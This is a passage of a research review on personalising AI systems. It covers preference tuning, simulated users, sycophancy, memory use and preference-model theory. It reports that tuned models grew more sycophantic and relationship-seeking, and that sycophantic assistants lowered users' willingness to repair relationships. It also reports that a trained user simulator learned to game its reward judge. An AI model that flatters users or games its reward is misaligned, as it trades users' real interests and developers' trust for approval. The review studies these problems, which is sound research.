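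| Personalised tuning | Everyone's labels | Ten vectors learned from this person's labels |
| Profile prompting | None | A text in the prompt |

The first three used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For profile prompting, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to this model or the 70-billion-parameter version. The prompt contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's past conversations and ratings.

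Each participant completed four trials, each on a different kind of topic: anything they liked, something related to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The original dataset covered the first three but not wellbeing. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw four anonymous responses in random positions and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The opening choice is the cleanest measure because at that point all four models have answered the same prompt.

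| Measure | Personalised tuning | Pooled tuning | Base | Profile prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating, compared with base | +5.8 | +4.3 | – | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, compared with base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, and their advantage was about as large in conversations about wellbeing. But pooled tuning alone achieved about three quarters of the gain in ratings. When participants chose between the two tuned models' opening responses, they picked the personalised one 53% of the time, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The two models' final rankings did not differ significantly either. The personalised model had a small but significant lead only in the ratings, where it scored 1.5 points higher.

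A difference this small is hard to detect. A head-to-head test would need about 2,600 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting a 53–47 split, but participants in PRISM-X chose one of the two tuned models only about 1,200 times. A study the size of FSPO's would probably miss such a difference even with the right baseline.

The 53% may also not reflect personalisation, because the trial did not give anyone another participant's vectors, and the two tuned models differed in their training as well as in the information they had about the person. The labels were two years old, which could have hidden some of the benefit, but 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

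Asking people which response feels personalised would not establish which one is, because in 79% of trials participants named the response they had already picked as their favourite. Their behaviour was also a poor guide to their preferences. The model that received their first message or the most text matched their stated favourite in only 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

Profile prompting did worse than giving the model no information. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and did not optimise the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with leading commercial models. Participants gave an average rating of 52 to models prompted with only demographic facts, 59 to those that also had a summary, and 65 to personalised tuning. Personalised tuning scored 5.8 points above the base model, which puts the base model at about 59. Profiles with a summary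 therefore seem to have made little difference compared with the base model, and the demographic-only profiles account for most of the loss.

### What people rewarded

Opening responses averaged 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for profile prompting. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so the tuned models' extra 49 characters should multiply their odds against the base model by 1.57^0.49, or about 1.25. The table compares such estimates with the odds Kirk and colleagues observed.

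| Model | Observed odds against base | Odds expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Pooled tuning | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Profile prompting | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On this rough calculation, length explains most of the pooled model's lead and all of profile prompting's deficit, but only about half of the personalised model's lead. The researchers also found that, after adjusting for length, the personalised model still had a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled model's lead shrank much more. Adjusting for length can overcorrect, because people may prefer a longer response for its useful detail.

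The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Among responses of equal length, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

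Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of what participants were rewarding. The added specificity corresponds to about 2.2 rating points, and the added flattery and friendliness together to about 1.8. These are associations, since nobody varied one trait while holding the others fixed. They still suggest that developers should score such traits separately, particularly because the researchers warn that some may harm people over longer use.

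After the trial, participants rated how acceptable they found six ways of personalising a model. Methods that ask people for their preferences averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Stating preferences and rating responses scored highest, while inferring preferences from psychological traits or bodily responses scored lowest. Participants saw the use of chat history as helpful but felt it gave them less control. They had all agreed to supply their preferences twice, so people in general may be less enthusiastic about methods that ask for them.

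### The same trial with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing each participant. The prompt contained the participant's demographic details and what they had written about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it ranked them after having its own conversations.

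| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Pairs of models in the right order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading real conversations | 0.99 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 79% | 68.8% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% |

The correlations are less impressive than they look because they cover only four models. A simulation can get a high value mainly by placing the two tuned models well above the other two. The version given real conversations wrongly ranked the pooled model first, above the personalised one.

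The ceiling of 68.8% is how often a participant's highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first in the same trial. It is a practical yardstick and not a strict limit. Suppose people report their true favourite with probability q and otherwise name one of the other three models at random. Two independent reports then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² / 3

For this to equal 0.688, q must be 0.82, so a predictor that knew everyone's true favourite would be right 82% of the time. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because participants gave both answers within minutes, and someone who misread a response could easily make the same mistake twice. If the researchers had asked again weeks later, people might have agreed with themselves less often.

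Always naming the personalised model as the participant's first choice is a better baseline than guessing. The odds in the final rankings imply that participants put that model first about 33% of the time, so this baseline would have done as well as the simulated users who held their own conversations. The simulated users who read the real conversations did better, but they got only about a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

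The order of the models caused some of the errors. Real participants ranked the model in each position best in 23% to 29% of trials, so position had little effect on them. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time. For those who only read conversations, the figures were 34% and 15%.

Simulated users also favoured familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, UK immigration or news from after GPT-4o's training. Simulated conversations varied much less from one user to the next than real ones, and the difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most.

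Simulated users' messages also sounded less natural, averaging 2.3 on a 10-point scale, compared with 7.3 for real users' messages. Real people wrote short, informal fragments, whereas GPT-4o wrote polished paragraphs, praised the assistant and often repeated details from its profile. As a result, the assistants gave simulated users more specific, more opinionated and more sycophantic answers. A flattering message from a real user tended to make the assistant's next response more flattering, but flattery from a simulated user had the opposite effect. Testing with simulated users therefore partly measures how the assistant behaves toward another language model.

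These results apply to a common but simple simulation method, and Kirk and colleagues say the results do not show the best that simulation can achieve. They advise developers who simulate preferences to randomise the order of responses, start conversations from current news and match the simulated users' style to that of real people.

### Why averages can be right when individuals are wrong

Imagine a simulator that knows nothing about individuals. It knows only that people rank the four models first in 33%, 31%, 20% and 16% of trials, and it picks a favourite at random in those proportions. Over thousands of trials, its totals match the real ones almost perfectly. But its chance of naming a given person's favourite is

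0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16² = 27%

This is barely better than guessing. Accurate totals are thus compatible with no knowledge of who prefers what.

Randomising the order has a similar effect, because a preference for the first position then helps each model equally often. The preference largely cancels out in the totals, but it can decide any one trial. The simulated users in PRISM-X also shared several general tastes with real people, such as a preference for longer, more specific and more sycophantic responses. The models differed in these ways, so general tastes were enough to rank them. Predicting where one person departs from those tastes requires information about that person, and the simulator has to use it correctly.

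A simulator can also seem accurate on personality tests without distinguishing between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's questionnaire answers from text they had written, and found that many predictions stayed close to the population average. If most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, predicting 3.5 for everyone is off by at most half a point for most of them, but doesn't show who scores higher. The researchers therefore looked separately at people with unusually low or high scores, which is a useful check for any simulator. The evidence that a model could predict individual differences was most convincing for GPT-4, but only for some traits.

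The choice of correlation also matters. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* distinguishes between comparing different people on one task and comparing one person's answers across many tasks. For personalisation, comparing people is more informative. If nearly everyone values accuracy more than humour in a response, a simulator that reproduces this pattern will get a high correlation within each person, even if it can't predict who likes humour most.

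### When the averages are wrong too

PRISM-X compared models that differed in ways most people cared about. Simulated totals can be much less accurate when the differences are subtler. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) collected 29 studies in which companies had asked a total of 2,073 people to choose between designs, mostly for websites and apps. GPT-4.1 received the same images and a description of the whole audience, then generated a set of answers. Its most popular design matched the real one in 53% of the 78 choices. GPT-5.2 matched in 65%, but the improvement could be due to chance.

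Simulating people one at a time made the results worse. The distribution of votes differed significantly from the real one in 91% of the choices, compared with 44% when GPT-4.1 simulated the whole audience at once. The individual simulations were too alike and often voted for the same design. Describing the audience's age, education and personality in detail made no clear difference.

The simulated explanations were generic too. Simulated users praised a button's visibility when all the designs had the same button, and none of them objected to every option, as some real participants did. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform companies use to run such tests with people, so they have an interest in the outcome. But their data come from real design decisions, which is rare in studies of simulated users.

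Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, compared six models with 321 Japanese high-school students. The students had rated feedback on their biology answers from 1 to 3 for qualities such as clarity. When GPT-5 had no information about the students, its average ratings for each combination of feedback type and quality had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the students' averages. Adding personality traits raised the correlation for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.43 to 0.71, but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.53 to 0.10. As with reward models, whether a profile helps may depend on the model.

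For individual ratings, the correlation was around 0.1 for many models without examples. Adding six earlier ratings by the same student raised it for every model, to 0.48 in the best case. This is one of the clearer signs that a few examples help to simulate an individual. But the researchers calculated the correlation over all students' ratings together, so some of the gain may come from learning which students give high marks in general. That would make the predicted scores more accurate without helping to choose between two pieces of feedback for the same student.

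Examples did not reliably improve the averages either, and they often made the larger models' rankings of feedback types less accurate. Models also overrated thorough feedback. GPT-5's average rating differed from the students' by at least a point in 65 cases, and it was higher in all of them. Nearly half of these cases involved feedback designed to cover everything needed for the right answer. Students may find such feedback too long, while the model rates it highly for being complete.

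Running the same simulator repeatedly would not reveal errors like these. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's top-ranked destinations stabilised after a few repetitions. But two large versions of Llama gave the same most likely destination for only 6 of 20 travellers, and their top five destinations overlapped little. The study has no human data, so it can't show which model is closer to real travellers. It shows that a stable answer may depend mostly on which model the developer used, and that comparing several models is an easy first check.

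### What interviews add

All these comparisons assume that the researchers know what to measure. Balepur and colleagues tested this assumption with MyScholarQA, a system that writes reports on scientific literature. It reads papers the user chooses, infers a profile of the user's interests and working style, and proposes ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on evaluation methods. The user can edit both the profile and the proposals before the system writes the report.

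The researchers first evaluated it in the usual way, using a language model as judge and synthetic users made from published papers. The judge found 97% of the statements in the best model's profiles accurate, and the reports beat those of every competing system on three of five measures. When a judge saw a user's profile, it preferred the personalised proposals to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in a pilot study, five real users liked the two kinds of proposal about equally.

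The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system with their own papers and questions. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. From their complaints about the rest, the researchers identified nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed. The percentages below are best read as shares of the complaints about each kind of output.

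| Output | Error | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the person's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something from a few papers to all their work | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a habit of the whole field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "you do X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Proposal | Restricts the report too much | 43.8% |
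| Proposal | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be useful | 38.0% |
| Report | Uses a format the person didn't want | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of an agreed proposal | 22.8% |

Several of these errors are easy for an outsider to miss. A statement such as "you list your contributions" can be true of a researcher's papers and still be useless, because nearly everyone in the field does it. This statement passed the automatic check, which tested only whether the papers supported it.

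After identifying the errors, the researchers tested whether four language models could find them. Each test case was an output that a participant had either liked or disliked, along with a definition of the quality being judged and six solved examples. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

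Automatic detection may still be possible. The interviews produced only about 280 complaints, spread over many kinds of error, so the test might not have revealed a judge's modest skill. Balepur and colleagues also note that a different prompt or a reward model trained on more data might do better. The interviews didn't compare personalised reports with generic ones under blind conditions, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how much personalisation helps. A developer could use interviews like these early on to decide what to measure in a later blind trial.

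### Simulators trained on human data

The simulated users so far were general models following a description. Newer simulators train on what real users wrote and fix some of the faults seen in PRISM-X. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model partly on the original PRISM conversations. A judge model is given a user's history and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated, and scores which is more likely to be real. The simulator gets a higher reward for a more convincing message. The researchers capped the reward because early versions learned to produce messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

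The researchers then asked 360 people to pick out the real message. People chose the simulated one 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% in Reddit discussions. Unnatural wording is therefore fixable. Even a version that only learned to imitate users' messages reached 49% in chat, so much of the improvement may not require an elaborate method. By contrast, the researchers found that GPT-5 tended to sound like an assistant when it played a user.

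*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to reproduce what a person would say as well as how they would say it. The simulator first describes the person's likely state of mind, including beliefs, goals, emotions and stance, and then writes the reply. Training rewards both steps for matching what the real person wrote. On a benchmark of six datasets, including book reviews, political comments and emails, it scored 16% higher on average than the best alternative, though absolute scores remained low, at about 13 out of 100.

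In a further test, 111 people answered questions about themselves, wrote a reply to a Reddit post and rated how similar three simulated replies were to their own. *HumanLM*'s reply was the most similar for 41% of them, compared with 31% and 28% for the other two simulators. *HumanLM* simulated individuals better than the other two did, though for most people another simulator's reply was at least as close.

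Both studies test predictions of what a person would write, which is a different task from predicting which response they would prefer. Many next messages are plausible for the same user, so a simulator can pass for a person while failing to predict that the user would have preferred a shorter answer. The training data in *MIMESIS* (2026) come closer to preferences because, besides conversations, they include users' own accounts of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the assistant's response.

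Researchers could test all three simulators on preferences with existing data, because Kirk and colleagues have released the real and simulated versions of their trial together. A simulator would read each participant's four conversations in random order and name the participant's favourite. To be useful for personalisation, it would have to do clearly better than both GPT-4o's 40% and the 33% from always naming the most popular model. Its developers would also have to keep these participants out of the training data, since some simulators, like the one from Wang and colleagues, already learn from PRISM. Until a simulator passes this test, developers can use simulated users to find obvious failures and discard clearly worse versions, but they need to test on real people to choose between a personalised model and a good pooled one.

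## When a predicted preference is not what the user wants

A model that predicts every choice correctly can still serve a person badly. Someone may choose a flattering answer over a more useful one, or have a real preference that doesn't apply to the current request. Most of the tests described so far can't detect this, because they treat the person's choice as the right answer.

### Selecting for approval

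Suppose responses vary in substance S and flattery F, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The user's choices depend on S + F, and the model has learned this exactly. But the benefit to the user is S − 0.5F, so flattery attracts them and does some harm.

The system writes 16 responses and shows the one with the highest predicted preference, S + F. The best of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, and S + F has a standard deviation of √2, so the chosen response scores 2.50 on average. Substance and flattery contribute 1.25 each to that score, so the average benefit is 1.25 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.62. If the system could select on the benefit directly, the average benefit would be 1.766 × √1.25 = 1.97.

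If flattery does more harm and the benefit is S − 1.5F, the same selection loses 0.62, so the user would be better off with a response picked at random. Selecting from more responses increases the loss, to 0.89 for the best of 100. The table also shows the cases where the system ignores flattery and where the user is right to value it.

| The system shows the best of 16 by | Benefit is S − 0.5F | Benefit is S − 1.5F | Benefit is S + F |
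|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted preference | 0.62 | −0.62 | 2.50 |
| Substance alone | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Benefit | 1.97 | 3.18 | 2.50 |

The user makes the same choices in all three columns, so a developer cannot tell which column applies from preference labels, however many there are. Finding out requires separately measuring how people fare. Ignoring flattery works fairly well in every column, but the developer must be able to score flattery separately, as PRISM-X tried to do with a language model.

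### Approval now and benefit later

Experiments on sycophancy show a similar conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not. Participants rated the affirming model's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who used it were also more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

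Preference training on the higher ratings would teach a model to affirm users more. The study measured what participants intended to do, and some may have had little to apologise for. But the affirming model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which a developer can check for in transcripts.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used an AI system had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. By the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social contact than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). This is a small difference on a secondary measure, and the sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people.

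In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The appeal of a friendly model can fade over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

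Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing, but participants grew more attached to them. Participants felt sadder when conversations with these versions ended than when conversations with the other versions did, and this gap widened. They did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typically used in training overestimate how much people will later approve of such behaviour.

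A developer could detect the fading appeal by asking for ratings again after a few weeks. But later ratings might not reveal the problem with sycophancy, because participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt more understood by the sycophantic model over time. Developers therefore also need to measure outcomes outside the conversation, such as satisfaction with friends or willingness to settle a dispute.

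The two studies differ somewhat on remedies. Ibrahim and colleagues think that letting users pick a style is unlikely to be enough, since most people picked the sycophantic version when given the choice. In the relationship study, people gradually came to like the more reserved versions better, so a model that scores worse at first may do better later.

### What people say and what they do

A person's stated wishes can also conflict with their behaviour. Someone may say they worry about privacy and still give a chatbot their medical history to get a better answer. A model will predict that they will share more if it learns from their behaviour, and that they will refuse if it learns from their statements.

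*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five published privacy studies. Each person had answered 7 to 10 questions about sharing data with AI systems, most with four or five possible answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when given the person's privacy attitudes and experience with AI, and 36.3% of the time when given no information about the person.

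Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, though the difference could be small. For Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 38.6% with attitudes and 39.3% with experience. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. However, the "behaviour" in the benchmark also consists of survey answers, such as how often people say they share their phone number, so the study compares general attitudes with answers about specific situations. Real behaviour may differ from both.

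When people's general statements about privacy conflict with their specific choices, more accurate predictions would not settle which a system should follow. People may share data because they judge the benefit worth it, or because they are tired of privacy questions and click "accept". An assistant that copies the second kind of choice repeats a lapse each time it shares data. A developer can look for people with this conflict and ask them for their reasons, which Flemings and Annavaram suggest as a richer source of information. Until the conflict is settled, asking before each new kind of disclosure is safer, because people can't easily take back data they have shared.

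### A true preference in the wrong place

An assistant with a memory may apply a real, stored preference where it doesn't belong. For example, it may put a hiking analogy in an answer about tax because the user likes hiking. Common test designs can miss this failure. If every test question depends on the user's profile, a system that always uses the profile will score well.

Suppose a preference is relevant to one request in five, and using it improves those responses by 10 points but makes the others 3 points worse. Always using it would lower the average score by 0.4 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4), but a test containing only relevant requests would show a 10-point gain.

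Newer benchmarks include requests where the right response is to leave the profile out. *OP-Bench* (2026) uses questions on topics outside the user's stored preferences, and a language model checks whether the assistant avoids unnecessary personal references. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for three failures:

- fatigue, where the system keeps returning to the same preference
- socially inappropriate use, where it reveals something private in the wrong setting
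- irrelevance, where the request needs no personalisation

It also checks whether the system stops using preferences that the user has told it to leave out.

Users can notice that an assistant remembers them without finding it any better. In the four-week relationship study, participants rated versions with access to past conversations at 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33 for versions without access. But memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model.

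One possible remedy is to have the model decide how much a preference matters before it responds. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the model three options: ignore the preference, take it into account, or let it determine the response. If the user is vegetarian, the model might ignore that when answering a question about car insurance, take it into account when suggesting restaurants near a theatre, and let it determine a weekly meal plan. The hard cases fall between these options, such as when the user is cooking dinner for friends who eat meat.

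### When comparisons do not identify one preference

Sometimes no single preference score can reproduce a set of choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when the Bradley–Terry model fits and what training learns when it doesn't. The model fits only if each response has a positive number h such that the odds of preferring A to B are h(A)/h(B). For three responses, this means that

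odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If people prefer A to B and B to C at odds of 2 to 1 each (67% of the time), they must prefer A to C at 4 to 1 (80%). If they are instead evenly split between A and C, perhaps because seeing those two together draws attention to a flaw in A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results.

Training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choices in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The table shows the result for this example with two mixes of data.

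| Pair | People's choices | Fitted model, equal numbers of each pair | Fitted model, ten times as many A–C pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| B over C | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| A over C | 50% | 61% | 52% |

When the data contain equal numbers of each pair, the model's strongest prediction is for the one pair on which people have no preference. With many A–C pairs, it predicts almost no preference at all. The people are the same in both cases, so what the model learns as their preference depends partly on which pairs the developer collected.

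More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when no single score fitted the choices, compared with 2.8 points when one did.

A developer can test whether the Bradley–Terry model fits by collecting repeated choices between pairs drawn from three responses, A, B and C. If it fits, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. The model always fits if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently. It may fit badly if someone made each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent. If the model does fit badly, the developer may need separate scores for different people or situations.

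Even when a single score can represent the preferences, the comparisons may not determine it well. Pukdee and colleagues show that learning is easier when the responses' true scores are far apart (a large margin) and the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in later use (connectivity). They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them all on general instructions. Training on Anthropic's dialogue data gave 74% accuracy, compared with 82% for training on general instructions. The learned margins were similar, at 10.8 and 11.3, but connectivity was almost three times as high for the general instructions. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies don't directly measure agreement with people.

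A user's choices between recipes may reveal very little about the legal advice they want, so a system that can ask only a few questions should ask about the kinds of request it will handle.

### Falling back on the typical person

When a system knows little about someone, it has to assume that they resemble other people. Suppose 80% of users want plain language, 20% want technical language, and each answer a user gives about this preference is wrong 20% of the time. Before a user answers anything, the system predicts plain language, which is already right for the majority. A user who wants technical language and says so once only brings the system to even odds. The system needs two such answers to predict technical language, and the chance that both are right is 64%. If only 5% of users want technical language, it needs three, and the chance that all are right is 51%.

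Assuming an average user gives good average accuracy because the errors fall on a minority. In *PrivacySim*, models that knew nothing about a person usually made this assumption. They were right 39.9% of the time for people with moderate concerns and experience, but only 33.9% for the people most concerned about privacy. When models were told about people's attitudes and experience, accuracy rose to 42.4% for concerned people with moderate experience of AI, but only to 37.3% for those with a lot. The researchers suspect that models wrongly take experience with AI as a sign of willingness to share data.

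The default may also favour the tastes of dominant cultures, because much of the models' training text comes from English-speaking countries. Galatolo and Beloucif's results suggest that standard preference training may strengthen this effect.

Reporting accuracy separately for people who differ from the majority makes the problem visible. It also helps to ask users early about preferences on which a minority differs strongly, and to let the system output "I don't know" instead of defaulting to the most common view.

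### Preferences that the system helps to form

Using a system can also change the preferences it is meant to predict. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which they had initially preferred.

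These choices came immediately after the conversation, so the effect might have worn off. In a further 28-day study with 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. The relationship study suggests that repetition matters too. After four weeks, interest in future AI companionship was about 6 points out of 100 higher among people who had used relationship-seeking models than among those who had used relationship-avoiding ones. An accompanying trial with only one conversation per person found no detectable difference a month later.

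A model trained on choices made after such exposure may predict those choices well because the system helped shape them. A rising approval rate could then mean that the system has learned what users want, or that users have adjusted to what it offers. To distinguish these explanations, developers can record people's preferences before they start using the system, randomly assign some of them to a different version, and ask both groups again after a break. A shift in preferences doesn't by itself prove harm, since learning about a better option is a legitimate reason to change one's mind.

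### Trusting an agent one helped to build

Letting people correct their own profile should reduce many of these errors, but it may make the remaining ones harder to see. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, each person corrected their description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and helped refine the agent if the answers differed.

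Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Yet when participants and agents separately answered questions on new scenarios, agreement ranged from nearly complete to almost none, depending on the person. The agents never chose a neutral answer, took strong positions more often than the participants did, and resembled one another much more than the participants did. The agents seemed most accurate on questions that most people answered the same way, so the personal description mattered least there.

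Fell suggests several reasons why participants trusted their agents. The interview usually ended with the agent giving a good answer, because participants had just corrected the bad ones. People also tend to accept general, flattering statements as accurate descriptions of themselves, and to value things they helped make. Participants also couldn't see that other people's agents gave much the same answers.

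Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised from the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by someone else. The agent seems to have helped this person work out what they thought, but it may have persuaded others to accept a view that only sounded better.

The study was small and had no comparison group of people who hadn't helped build their agents, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. It also didn't measure how consistent people's own answers were, and few of them had settled views on energy. But the test is easy to copy. Before an agent acts for someone, that person can answer several new questions without seeing the agent's answers, then check how often the answers match. Fell also recommends limiting agents to decisions on which they have shown good agreement with the user,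 and presenting them as well-informed advisers rather than copies of the user.

### When to respect the choice anyway

One could object that adults are entitled to choose a flattering assistant, and that designers have no special insight into what is good for them. Feeling understood is a benefit in itself, and someone might knowingly accept a drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction with other people in exchange for it. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) followed 16 young adults with AI romantic partners. Participants reported better wellbeing, new social skills and higher standards for future partners, but they also described the relationship as a drug they could not quit and felt less interested in dating people. It isn't clear that an outsider could weigh these effects better than the participants could.

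People's choices also help predict who will benefit from an option. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people who had chosen an AI rated it well above a human listener. Those who had wanted a human rated the AI more satisfying than the human, but not significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment. A language model used to score the conversations rated the AI equally empathetic with both groups. A developer who gave everyone the option with the higher average rating would have ignored the difference between the groups.

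The selection example gives a rough estimate of when overriding a user's choice is worthwhile. If the user is right to value flattery, ignoring it lowers the benefit from 2.50 to 1.77. If flattery is harmful and the benefit is really S − 1.5F, ignoring it raises the benefit from −0.62 to 1.77. If these are the only two possibilities, overriding the choice raises the average benefit when the chance of harm exceeds about 23%. The threshold should be higher in practice because the calculation leaves out the value people place on making their own decisions.

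A developer therefore needs evidence of harm before overriding a preference, and the best evidence is an outcome that users care about. A user who says they can't stop using an AI companion gives a stronger reason to intervene than a designer who finds the relationship distasteful. Developers should be just as wary of their own reasons for not intervening, since they benefit when flattery brings users back. Small changes are easier to justify than refusals. For example, an assistant can stay warm while mentioning how the other person in a quarrel might see it, and a user who only wants sympathy can ask it not to mention this.
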